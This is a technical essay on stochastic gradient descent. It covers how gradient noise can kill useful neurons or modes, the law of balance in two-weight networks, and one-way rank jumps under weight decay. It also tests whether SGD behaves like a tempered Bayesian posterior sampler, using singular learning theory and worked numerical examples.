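The proof tracks the sum and the difference of the two weights. The neuron is almost linear when the weights are close to zero, and the sum and difference both follow the geometric Brownian motion from the double well. If σ′(0) and the slope are positive, the average gradient makes the sum grow and the difference shrink, while the noise lowers the logarithms of both at the same rate. The dead state is attractive when the noise lowers the logarithm of the sum faster than the average gradient raises it.

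Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 32 points with y equal to x plus a little noise. The slope is then about 1, and a dead neuron raises the mean squared error by about 1, nearly all the variance of the labels. They simulated 1,000 neurons, and the fraction whose weights ended within 0.01 of zero rose abruptly at the predicted noise level. However, the weights started at around 0.001, so the simulation shows that noise can stop a neuron from starting to learn, but not that it can kill a working one.

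Suppressing a neuron with so much support also takes very strong noise. For a slope of 1 and σ′(0) = 1, the threshold is ζ² = 2/η. At η = 0.1, the label noise must have a standard deviation of about 4.5, more than four times that of the labels themselves.

In a 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues tested a single working neuron with the swish activation, x times the logistic sigmoid of x. They used 100 data points with labels 0.1 swish(x) + 0.9ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The training loss has two local minima, one sharper than the other, and a saddle where both weights are zero and the neuron is dead. Runs that started at either minimum stayed there at small learning rates, moved to the saddle at larger ones and diverged at still larger ones. An analysis based on the mean squared distance would predict that SGD moves from the sharper minimum to the flatter one. On new data, the dead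 neuron did much better than the flatter minimum and slightly worse than the sharper one.

### Two weights and an exact threshold

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solve a model in which the noise comes from sampling the data. The network multiplies its input by two weights, u and w, and the loss on one sample is (uwx − y)². They use the continuous-time equation with noise level T = η/B.

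Let v = uw. The gradient on u is 2(vx² − xy)w, and the gradient on w is 2(vx² − xy)u. Both contain the same random factor, so their averages and their random parts cancel in the equation for u² − w². The only remaining term is the correction for random motion, which makes u² − w² decay at the rate 4T Var[vx² − xy]. Training therefore drives the weights toward u = w or u = −w, a result that Ziyin and colleagues call the law of balance. Gradient descent with very small steps and no noise would keep u² − w² constant.

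Now suppose that u = w > 0 and that x and y are positively correlated, so E[xy] > 0. Close to zero, the average gradient makes log u grow at the rate 2E[xy]. The noise in log u has variance 4T Var[xy] per unit of time, and as in the double well, half of this variance counts against growth. Therefore

growth rate of log u = 2E[xy] − 2T Var[xy].

The rate is negative when T exceeds the critical noise level

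T_c = E[xy] / Var[xy].

On the line u = −w, the output has the wrong sign. The average gradient then also shrinks the weights, so they go to zero at every noise level.

The single-neuron theorem has the same form. Label noise of variance ζ² adds ζ²E[x²] to Var[xy]. The remaining factor of two comes from a different scaling of the loss.

Suppose y = 0.1x + ε, where x and ε are independent normal variables with mean zero and unit variance. Then E[xy] = 0.1 and Var[xy] = 1.02, so T_c ≈ 0.098. The average loss is (v − 0.1)² + 1, which is 1.00 for the best neuron and 1.01 for a dead one. This average is over the whole distribution, so the neuron is useful on new data too. With η = 0.2, the neuron dies at a batch size of one, where T is about twice T_c, but survives at a batch size of four, where T is 0.05.

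The continuous-time equation is accurate here even at such a large learning rate. Near zero, a discrete step with a batch size of one multiplies u + w by 1 + 2ηxy. Numerical integration gives a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.04 per step, nearly the same as the continuous-time rate.

More generally, if y = kx + ε with small k, the neuron lowers the loss by k², while T_c is close to k. A neuron that lowers the loss by 0.0001 therefore dies once T exceeds about 0.01, as it does with η = 0.1 and a batch size of eight.

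### Why the fluctuations shrink

Let g(v) = Var[vx² − xy]. Below T_c, the long-run density of v for a neuron that starts alive is

p(v) ∝ v^(−3/2) g(v)^(−1) exp( −(1/2T) ∫ (E[x²]v − E[xy]) / (v g(v)) dv ), for v > 0.

Ziyin and colleagues also give the integral in closed form. Near v = 0, g(v) is close to Var[xy], and the density is proportional to v raised to the power T_c/(2T) − 3/2. This exponent reaches −1 at T = T_c, where the distribution collapses to a delta distribution at v = 0, as in the double well.

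In the example with y = 0.1x + ε, g(v) stays close to 1 over most of the range where v lies. Treating it as constant at 1.02 gives a gamma distribution with mean 0.1 − 1.02T and variance of about 2.08T(T_c − T):

| Noise level T | Mean of v | Standard deviation of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| 0.098 or more | 0 | 0 |

The fluctuations of v grow with the noise level up to about half of T_c and then shrink to zero. Ziyin and colleagues call this fluctuation inversion. It happens because the random changes in v are proportional to v near zero, so they shrink as stronger noise pushes v toward zero.

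They observed a similar effect in a small tanh network. When they trained both layers, the fluctuations disappeared before training became unstable. The effect may also explain why, in the experiment with the ambiguous label, the average loss stayed at 2.5 over a wide range of large learning rates and training diverged at about η = 0.11 with almost no increase in fluctuations beforehand.

None of this happens if a single weight v replaces the product uw, although both models represent the same functions. The gradient noise at v = 0 then has variance 4Var[xy] instead of zero, so v never stays there. Raising T widens the distribution of v but does not collapse it. Whether the neuron dies therefore depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the data.

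Adding neurons does not prevent this, because in a wider network with output Σuᵢwᵢx, the threshold T_c is the same for every neuron. Above it, all of them die and the network learns nothing. When different weight pairs handle different inputs, some can die while others survive. In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained 200 pairs on a sparse regression problem whose best solution uses half of them. SGD found that solution at small learning rates but used fewer pairs at large ones.

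In these cases the noise has to outweigh a signal in the data. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a setting without such a signal in *Learning the identity*. They trained linear residual networks on noisy examples of the identity function, which the residual connections already compute when all weights are zero. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, SGD drove the weights to zero without any weight decay. Many other weight settings fit the data equally well, so the noise could move the weights to zero without overcoming a loss gap.

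### Noise modes and real modes

A dead neuron raises the loss on the training data but can lower the error on new data. Chen and colleagues show how this can happen in a teacher-student model. The teacher is a fixed low-rank linear map that generates the training labels, to which they add noise. The student is a two-layer linear network trained on these noisy labels.

The matrix of correlations between inputs and labels splits into modes by singular value decomposition. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output and has a strength s, its singular value. Under four assumptions, the student learns every mode separately. Its weight in each layer then follows the double-well equation with μ = s and squared noise strength ηζ², where ζ² is again the variance of label noise added afresh at each step. Collapse in the double well requires squared noise above 2μ, so a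 mode dies when

s < ηζ²/2.

The stationary density also gives the average strength of a surviving mode, s − ηζ²/2. On average, noise therefore subtracts the same amount from every surviving mode, and it removes modes that are too weak.

Some of the modes come from the teacher and others only from label noise. Chen and colleagues tell them apart using random matrix theory, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. If the teacher matrix is large and square, strengths can be scaled so that noise alone produces modes between 0 and 2. On this scale, a teacher mode of strength t appears in the data with strength t + 1/t if t is greater than 1, and is lost among the noise modes otherwise. For example, a teacher mode of strength 2 appears at 2.5, while a mode that appears at 1.5 is almost certainly noise.

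Fully learning any mode lowers the total squared training error by s². A noise mode has no counterpart in the teacher, so learning it raises the squared error on new inputs by the same s² (when the inputs have unit variance). When SGD removes a noise mode, it therefore raises the training error and lowers the test error, each by s².

The threshold depends only on strength, so strong noise also damages real modes. Suppose ηζ² = 4.4, which puts the threshold at 2.2. All noise modes die, but the real mode at 2.5 has an average strength of only 0.3. If the learning rate then falls tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.22 and the real mode recovers to about 2.28. The noise mode at 1.5 is now above the threshold too and starts to grow again, but from an extremely small value. If the high learning rate lasted 100 units of time, where one unit is 1/η steps, the noise mode typically needs about 55 units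 to return, while the real mode needs about two. Stopping training between these two times keeps the real mode and leaves out the noise mode, and a longer period at the high learning rate widens this window.

Chen and colleagues simulated a rank-8 teacher with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. They trained the student for 50,000 steps at η = 3 and 10,000 more at η = 0.3, and averaged over 256 runs. Students with more gradient noise had lower test error after the drop in learning rate. In a version without added label noise, smaller batches had the same effect.

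The theory makes restrictive assumptions. It requires that the inputs have equal variance in all directions, that the two layers start balanced, and that both the student's initial weights and the label noise line up with the modes in the data. The balance assumption is harmless, since noise in this model balances the layers anyway. The alignment assumption matters more, because it removes the sideways noise that can drive SGD away from an invariant set. In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues did not impose this alignment when they trained two-layer networks with 200 inputs, 200 hidden units and 200 outputs on noisy copies of the input. By treating each direction separately, they predicted where the rank of the weights would start to fall. The prediction agreed well with the results for both linear and tanh networks, so the one-direction threshold can be a good guide even when its assumptions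 do not hold exactly.

### One-way jumps under weight decay

Weight decay can turn the dead state into a minimum. In the two-weight network, adding the penalty γ(u² + w²) to the loss lowers T_c to (E[xy] − γ)/Var[xy]. With y = 0.1x + ε, setting γ = 0.05 halves T_c. At γ = 0.1, T_c is zero and the neuron dies without any noise.

With more than two layers, the dead state is a local minimum for any positive γ. Near zero, a product of three or more weights changes the loss only to third order or higher, while the penalty is quadratic and therefore dominates. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies such networks on matrix completion, where the network must reproduce the known entries of a matrix and fill in the missing ones. The regularized loss can have local minima at several ranks, and gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is higher than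 the data require.

Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can jump from a high rank to a lower one but not back. For each rank r, they define a region that contains all minima of rank r or less and none of higher rank. If γ and η are small enough, SGD never leaves this region once inside. If r is at least 1, SGD also reaches the region with probability 1 from any starting point.

SGD cannot leave this region because the data have little effect on very small singular values. The data gradient for such a value is multiplied by the other layers' correspondingly small weights, while weight decay shrinks the value at a steady rate. So once a singular value is small enough, it keeps shrinking whichever samples SGD draws.

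SGD enters the region only after an unlikely sequence of samples. If it draws entries from only r columns of the matrix for long enough, the weights for the other columns receive no gradient from the data and decay to almost zero. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the proof shows that this has a probability of at least (r/d)^t, where t is of order 1/(γη) steps, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 2, r = 1, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, even t = 50 gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁵.

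In an experiment with those values of γ and η, the jump came after only about 2,000 steps, so real jumps probably do not need such an unlikely sequence. The task was to complete a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries of 1, a lower-left entry of 0.25 and the upper-right entry missing. Filling in 4 gives a matrix of rank one. Wang and Jacot copied the network at different times during training and trained the copies further with much smaller γ and η. Only the copies made after the jump filled in the right value.

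In this example SGD moves to a minimum with a higher regularized loss. When a three-layer network represents a matrix, the smallest possible penalty is 3γ times the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/3. This is about 7.9γ for the rank-one completion and 5.9γ for the lowest-penalty rank-two completion. For small γ, the jump from rank two to rank one therefore raises the regularized loss by about 2γ.

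The same process can also reduce the rank below what the data require. Suppose the training data contain all four entries of the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A rank-two matrix can bring the loss close to zero, but the best rank-one matrix has an average loss of 0.125 (with squared errors halved, as Wang and Jacot do). Their theorem implies that SGD still ends at rank one or lower if training continues long enough, so they recommend stopping before the rank falls too far.

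Jumps can take a very long time, however, and Wang and Jacot had difficulty finding settings where gradient descent fails but SGD jumps within a reasonable time. In a harder version of the task, none of five three-layer networks jumped, but all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps. The proof also assumes that SGD draws each entry independently. In practice, training usually goes through a shuffled data set, which limits how long SGD can go without drawing from a given column.

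Noise plays a different role here than in stochastic collapse at a saddle. It carries SGD from one minimum to another, but weight decay keeps SGD there, even if the learning rate is later lowered. The one-way jumps also conflict with a common model of SGD as gradient descent plus constant Gaussian noise, in which jumps in both directions always have positive probability.

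## The view that SGD is a tempered Bayesian sampler

The view that SGD samples a tempered posterior starts from that same model, gradient descent plus constant Gaussian noise. Suppose that the gradient noise of a single sample has variance σ² in every direction and at every θ. The continuous-time equation becomes

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √T σ dW,

which is the Langevin equation that physicists use for a particle in a fluid at constant temperature. Its long-run density is proportional to e^(−2L(θ)/(Tσ²)). With a flat prior this is exactly a tempered posterior, with βn = 2/(Tσ²) and therefore a temperature of

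1/β = nTσ²/2.

With 10,000 samples, η = 0.1, B = 16 and σ² = 1, the temperature is about 31, so the data have about a thirtieth of the weight they have in the ordinary posterior.

The factor n matters for the comparison at the local maximum. There, more data made the ordinary posterior favor the minima as strongly as one likes, while SGD behaved the same. But the temperature of this sampler rises in proportion to n, so its distribution does not change with n either. (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* has n in the denominator of its temperature, but the noise covariance in the same paper leads to the formula above.)

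Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, state that SGD would follow a Langevin equation, at a temperature proportional to its noise level, if the gradient covariance were the same everywhere and proportional to the identity matrix. Real gradient noise has neither property, so the case for the tempered-sampler view depends on how much of this conclusion holds without them.

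### Quadratic minima and whole functions

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, let the noise differ between directions. They assumed that it is Gaussian with a constant covariance Σ of full rank, that the steps are small, and that SGD stays near a minimum where the loss is ½θᵀAθ with A positive definite. The long-run distribution is then Gaussian, and its covariance matrix S satisfies

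AS + SA = TΣ.

The posterior around the same minimum is also Gaussian, with covariance A⁻¹/n. If Σ is σ² times the identity, then S = (Tσ²/2)A⁻¹, so SGD's distribution has the same shape as the posterior and differs only in temperature. If Σ equals A, as it does at the minimum of a log-likelihood loss when the model describes the data correctly, then S is T/2 times the identity, and SGD spreads equally far in every direction. With curvatures of 1 and 100, the posterior is ten times as wide in the flat direction as in the steep one, so no single temperature makes the two distributions agree.

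Mandt and colleagues therefore derived the constant learning rate that brings SGD closest to the ordinary posterior, η = 2Bd/(n Tr Σ), where d is the number of parameters and Tr Σ is the total noise variance. In the isotropic example with σ² = 1 and B = 16, this is 0.0032. They also showed that multiplying each gradient by a suitably scaled Σ⁻¹ turns SGD into an exact posterior sampler under their assumptions. In a linear regression on wine quality data, the spread of SGD closely matched the predicted covariance.

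The theory describes SGD after it has settled in a valley, and Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail earlier, while SGD is still searching for one. Because A is positive definite, every minimum that the theory covers has λ = d/2, so the preference for low λ cannot appear in it.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with Bayesian inference over functions rather than parameters, without assuming anything about the shape of the minima. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They estimated each function's probability under SGD from a million training runs, and its posterior probability from a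 million samples of a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide Bayesian network.

The same few tens of functions took up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The correlation also held, sometimes more loosely, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main preference for simple functions is already present in the untrained network and that SGD adds only smaller corrections.

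This is strong evidence about networks that fit their training data. But Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy and discarded runs that never reached it, so their sample excludes any run in which SGD killed neurons the network needed to fit the data. A network whose neurons died without changing any of the 100 answers would count as the same function as one in which they survived.

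### Diffusion through a porous loss surface

Neither result explains how SGD in a degenerate landscape could come to resemble a posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes a mechanism.

If a network's weights followed Brownian motion, their distance R from the starting point would grow as t^(1/2). Late in training, R grows more slowly, roughly as t^(1/d_walk), where d_walk, the walk dimension, is greater than 2. Similarly slow diffusion occurs when a fluid seeps through a porous material, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the low-loss parameters as the pores.

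To connect the speed of travel to the shape of the pores, they use two more dimensions. One is λ, which they treat as the fractal dimension of the low-loss region. The other is the spectral dimension d_s, defined so that the volume that SGD has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). If the volume within reach at distance R is of order R^λ, setting it equal to t^(d_s/2) gives R ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)), and therefore

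d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

They take this relation from the physics of porous media, where it is known as the Alexander–Orbach relation.

It yields an effective diffusion coefficient. Crossing a distance ξ takes a time of order ξ^d_walk, and a diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by a time, so

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Here ξ is the scale over which one averages out the fine structure of the loss surface.

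The last step is to find the steady state. In a region where λ, and hence D_ξ, is roughly constant, the probability density stops changing when diffusion outward balances drift down the gradient. The density that achieves this is

p(θ) ∝ e^(−γL(θ)/D_ξ),

where γ is the strength of the drift (and not weight decay, as earlier). The slow diffusion itself drops out, since it affects how long the balance takes to arrive and not what it is. Comparing p with the likelihood e^(−nL) gives β = γ/(nD_ξ), so SGD samples a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how freely it can move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe this as the Bayesian posterior corrected for accessibility, because SGD cannot reach some regions in a reasonable time.

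They also derive a reason why SGD stays longer where λ is low. Under isotropic noise along the flat directions, the average time to leave a region with loss below ε is proportional to the region's volume, ε^λ, divided by a factor for how easy the exits are to find.

Identifying λ with a dimension is loose, though. A fractal dimension describes how volume grows with distance, and λ describes how it grows with the loss tolerance. If the loss is quadratic in d′ of d directions and constant in the others, the zero-loss set has dimension d − d′ and λ is d′/2, so λ falls as the dimension of the set rises. The effect of λ on temperature is not settled either. For ξ above 1, a higher λ lowers D_ξ at fixed d_s, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker say, but for ξ below 1 it raises D_ξ, and their test against the posterior uses ξ = 0.5.

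### Experiments and assumptions

Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured the movement of weights in several kinds of network. They continued training small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 16. They also fine-tuned image models on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of 200 image classes, first with Adam and then for 2,000 steps with SGD. In every case a power law fitted the displacement well, with r² of 0.98 or higher:

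| Model | λ | d_s | Exponent of t in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

All the exponents are below ½, as the theory requires. For the image models, they are so small that 2,000 steps increase the displacement by about 3% or less.

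These fits establish slow diffusion but provide little evidence about λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated λ and the exponent and calculated d_s from them, so the relation between the three quantities holds by construction. Their predicted inequality d_s ≤ λ only restates that the exponent is at most ½. More independent evidence comes from fully connected networks on MNIST, where the average λ correlated strongly with the total displacement when batches were large and learning rates low. Yet in 50 runs of one architecture from different initial weights, λ stayed between about 18 and 24 while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. Something other than λ must determine most of the variation in speed between those runs.

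They tested the steady state on a simpler problem, separating two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 512 points, for 200 epochs at η = 0.01 and B = 128, and dropped the runs that did not converge. The solutions concentrated at low λ. To approximate the posterior, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds artificial isotropic noise to the gradient steps. They then clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share under SGD and SGLD. SGD favored one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected the SGD distribution with the formula for D_ξ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the posterior, which is zero for identical distributions, was only 0.009.

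This number makes the agreement look more decisive than it is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking which value made the theoretical SGD distribution fit the observed one. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, so the reference depended on the solutions it was meant to check. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing proofs that SGLD samples a whole posterior need conditions that degenerate networks probably violate. They did find that such samplers recover λ near a given solution in deep linear networks, so SGLD is more trustworthy within a cluster than for comparing the weights of different clusters.

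Four assumptions affect whether the theory extends to dead neurons. Batches must be large enough that estimation noise does not dominate the dynamics. For the result on escape times, the noise along flat directions must be isotropic. The diffusion coefficient must be approximately a single number. Finally, a steady state must exist. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that label noise could instead maintain a permanent flow of probability, a case they leave for later work. In the ICLR abstract, they limit the claim to vanilla SGD and qualify the steady state with "if it exists".

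The single diffusion coefficient is the most doubtful of these. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take the diffusion matrix to be about T times the matrix of second derivatives, and prove that it gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as T approaches zero, but this happens only because the whole matrix shrinks to zero. If the second derivatives are 1 and 0 in two directions, the diffusion coefficients are T and 0. Their difference vanishes as T does, yet at every positive T one direction has noise and the other has none. The steady state depends on the ratio of L to D, so the relative sizes of the diffusion coefficients matter however small T is. The proof therefore does not justify ignoring places where the noise disappears in some directions, such as invariant sets.

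### Drift toward lower λ

If the noise really is constant and isotropic, the preference for degenerate solutions has a firmer mathematical basis. Larsson studies the equation

dθ = −κ∇L(θ) dt + √2 dW

for large κ, where κ plays the role of βn. The loss can be any nonnegative real-analytic function, meaning one that equals a convergent power series around each point, and the process starts where the loss is zero.

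When κ is large, the process stays close to the zero-loss set. Larsson divides this set into strata, each containing the points with a given λ and m, and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each stratum. Within the domain under study, the motion can leave a stratum only for one with a lower λ, or with the same λ and a higher m.

His example is the two-parameter loss

L = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂),

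which is zero on both coordinate axes. On the x₁-axis away from the origin, the loss grows as the power 2k₂ of the distance to the axis, so λ = 1/(2k₂). On the x₂-axis, λ = 1/(2k₁).

Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis. The loss pulls x₂ back toward zero so strongly that x₂ fluctuates much faster than x₁ moves. At a given x₁, the density of x₂ is proportional to e^(−κL), so the typical size of x₂ is proportional to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂). The low-loss channel around the axis thus becomes wider toward the origin. The drift of x₁ is −(2k₁/x₁)κL, and the average of κL over the fluctuations of x₂ is 1/(2k₂), whatever x₁ is. This gives

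dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dW.

The pull toward the origin comes from the widening of the channel, not from the loss on the axis, which is zero everywhere.

If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, then L = x₁⁴x₂². On the x₁-axis, λ is ½ and the drift is −2/x₁. Starting from x₁ = 1, the process takes half a unit of time on average to reach the origin. In Larsson's scaling a unit of time is 1/η² SGD steps, so at η = 0.01 half a unit is about 5,000 steps. The process then continues along the x₂-axis, where λ is ¼ and the drift is only −1/(2x₂), too weak to hold it at the origin. It passes through the origin repeatedly but never moves back out along the x₁-axis.

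When k₁ = k₂, both axes have the same λ. The drift along either axis is −1/x, which is just strong enough to trap the process once it reaches the origin, where λ is unchanged but m is 2. Larsson's dynamics therefore break ties in the same direction as free energy. When k₁ = k₂ = 1, the loss is a²b², which Levine uses to illustrate multiplicity.

Larsson proves that the Dirichlet forms, mathematical expressions that encode the motion on each stratum, converge as κ grows. He does not prove that the process itself converges to this limiting motion, and he leaves open how to join the separate motions into one process. His method covers weight decay, which adds an inward pull along each stratum, but it does not cover activations such as ReLU, which are not analytic, or extend directly to more general noise. Since the process never leaves the zero-loss set, the theorem also does not show how much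 SGD would raise the loss to reach a lower λ.

### Energies that depend on the noise

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, reach a position between this view and the one based on vanishing noise. They analyze the discrete steps of SGD rather than a continuous-time equation. This choice matters because the equation tracks SGD over a fixed time, but the time the equation takes to reach its long-run distribution grows exponentially as η falls.

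Their result concerns the critical points of the loss, where the average gradient is zero, grouped into connected sets. For small η, the long-run share of time that SGD spends near set i is roughly proportional to

e^(−Eᵢ/η).

This has the form of a Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, with η as the temperature and Eᵢ as the energy. The energies depend on how difficult it is for SGD to move between critical sets. A path is difficult if the noise must be unusually large, or unusually well aligned, to push SGD along it. Eᵢ is the lowest total difficulty of a network of paths that leads from all the other sets to set i.

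If the noise in the batch gradient has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, the energy of a critical set is 2/σ² times its loss, up to a shared constant. This agrees with the Langevin formula. With σ² = 1, SGD spends about 1.2 times as much time at a minimum whose loss is lower by 0.01 when η = 0.1, and 5 × 10⁸ times as much when η = 0.001. For other kinds of noise, the energies can rank the minima differently from their losses, so the minimum that SGD visits most often may not have the lowest loss. For example, if the noise variance near a minimum is proportional to the loss, as some experiments on deep networks suggest, its flatness can matter more than its depth.

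Azizian and colleagues also prove that for every set of saddles or local maxima there is a set of minima that SGD visits exponentially more often. This theorem does not apply to the one-parameter examples, where SGD converges to a local maximum, because it assumes that the noise covariance is positive definite at every point, so that there is noise in every direction. Those examples have no noise at θ = 0, and on the set where a neuron is dead there is no noise perpendicular to the set. The theorem also assumes that the cost of moving between any two critical sets is finite, which they call a purely technical assumption. SGD can never leave an invariant set, so the cost of leaving it is infinite.

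The requirement that the noise be positive definite is hard to meet even away from invariant sets. The covariance of n sample gradients has rank at most n − 1, so batch noise alone cannot meet it in a network with n or more parameters. Mandt and colleagues face the same difficulty and suggest adding a little isotropic noise to the gradients. With this noise, SGD can always leave a dead state eventually, as it could leave the maximum of the double well.

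### The reply about dead neurons

A defender of the tempered-posterior view can still answer that we should expect dead neurons from a hot posterior. This answer is reconstructed from the free energy formula. Hennick and De Baerdemacker supply its main premise, that SGD samples at a temperature other than 1, but they do not discuss dead neurons.

Suppose that killing a neuron raises the loss by ΔL and lowers λ by Δλ. Because tempering replaces n by βn in the free energy, the tempered posterior prefers the dead neuron if

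βn ΔL < Δλ log(βn).

Take ΔL = 0.01, Δλ = 1 and n = 10,000. The working neuron wins easily in the ordinary posterior. The Langevin formula with η = 0.1, B = 16 and σ² = 1 gives βn = 320. The left side is then 3.2 and the right side about 5.8, which makes the dead neuron about 13 times as probable. The balance tips at a temperature of about 15. (At such a low βn, the terms that the free energy formula omits could change these odds considerably.)

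On this account, the ordinary posterior gives the dead region almost no weight because it is the wrong posterior to compare with SGD. Raising η or lowering B raises the temperature T, so the account also predicts that more neurons die as T increases, which matches the experiments.

A training loss above the minimum is also not evidence against such a sampler, because the sampler's own total loss is above the minimum by about λ/β on average. For λ = 10, n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, that is 0.009 per sample, nearly all of the loss that the dead neuron adds in the example. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the size of Δλ and on whether the temperature it requires matches the noise level at which neurons actually die.

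## Whether a higher temperature would account for the dead neurons

The example that made the reply plausible assumed that killing a neuron lowers λ by 1. We can calculate the actual change in λ for the two-weight network, where SGD kills a useful neuron once the noise level T exceeds about 0.098.

### Two weights

In the earlier example, the output is vx with v = uw, and the data follow y = 0.1x + ε. If we treat the variance of ε as known, the negative log-likelihood of one sample is ½(vx − y)² plus a constant, which is half the training loss used earlier. A dead neuron raises this by 0.005 per sample, which adds 50 nats to the free energy when n = 10,000. Each nat, or unit of free energy, divides the posterior weight by e, so the worse fit lowers the weight of the dead state by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

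To overcome this, the dead state would need to be much more degenerate than the valley of minima where uw = 0.1. Near any point in the valley, the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other, so λ = ½ and m = 1. Near u = w = 0, the average loss differs from its value at the dead point by

−0.1uw + ½u²w².

The first term is negative whenever u and w have the same sign, so the dead point is a saddle and has no λ of its own. If the true slope were 0 instead of 0.1, the first term would vanish and the loss would have the same form as Levine's example a²b², with λ = ½ and m = 2. Even on this generous assumption, killing the neuron would not lower λ. Only the multiplicity term would favor it, lowering the free energy by log log n ≈ 2.2 nats, compared with the 50 nats that killing the neuron adds.

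That figure also omits the constant terms of the free energy. With a standard normal prior on each weight, evaluating the integrals gives an advantage of only about 0.8 nats.

Researchers face the same problem when they estimate λ during training, as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) does, because a half-trained network may not be at a minimum. In one experiment, Furman and Lau dealt with this by replacing the training labels with the network's current outputs, which makes the current parameters a global minimum. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs, and the estimate rose each time SGD moved from one saddle to the next. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes a similar change, measuring volume by how far the network's outputs move instead of how much the loss rises.

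For the dead neuron, using the network's own outputs as labels amounts to setting the true slope to zero. With n = 10,000 and a standard normal localizing prior, the estimator defined by Lau and colleagues then gives about 0.38, which slowly approaches ½ as n grows. The estimator fails with the real labels because it subtracts the loss at the chosen point from the average loss nearby, and a sampler that starts at a saddle moves into the valley, where the loss is lower. The estimate is then about −4.9, although λ can never be negative.

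Raising the temperature weakens the fit term, because tempering replaces n with an effective sample size of βn. The 50 nats shrink in proportion to βn and equal the multiplicity term when βn is about 350, at a temperature of about 29. However, the posterior for v is then centered near 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The data are too weak at that temperature to rule out a slope of zero, but the posterior does not concentrate there.

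The next table shows how much posterior probability lies within 0.01 of v = 0 at different temperatures, again with a standard normal prior on each weight.

| Effective sample size βn | Temperature for n = 10,000 | Weight with v between −0.01 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 350 | 29 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0 | infinite | 4% |

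The posterior never puts much more than 10% of its probability near zero slope. Above a temperature of about 100, that share falls again because the posterior spreads out to large positive and negative slopes. SGD above its critical noise level, by contrast, puts all its probability at zero. A prior concentrated near zero could raise the percentages in the table, but the dead neuron would then be due to the prior rather than the temperature.

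### Wider linear networks

In wider networks, a dead mode can lower λ. Consider a two-layer linear network with h inputs, h hidden units and h outputs, which computes BAx from an input x. Suppose that the true map from inputs to outputs has rank r, so that r modes are alive. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, and Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe derived its λ and m in 2005. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, tabulate their formula for all layer widths. When the widths are equal, it simplifies to

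λ = (h + r)(3h − r)/8, with m = 1, if 3h + r is even.

If 3h + r is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2. For h = 1, the formula gives λ = 1/2 at both ranks, with m = 2 at rank 0 and m = 1 at rank 1. This agrees with the two-weight network.

Suppose that the inputs and the label noise have unit variance. Removing a mode of strength s then costs s²/2 per sample, or ns²/2 in total. The posterior prefers to drop the mode when this is less than the reduction in the other two terms of the free energy. For h = 10 and n = 10,000, the results are:

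| Change in rank | Change in λ | Change in m | Posterior drops modes weaker than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | 50 to 50 | 1 to 2 | 0.021 |
| 8 to 7 | 49.5 to 49 | 1 to 2 | 0.037 |
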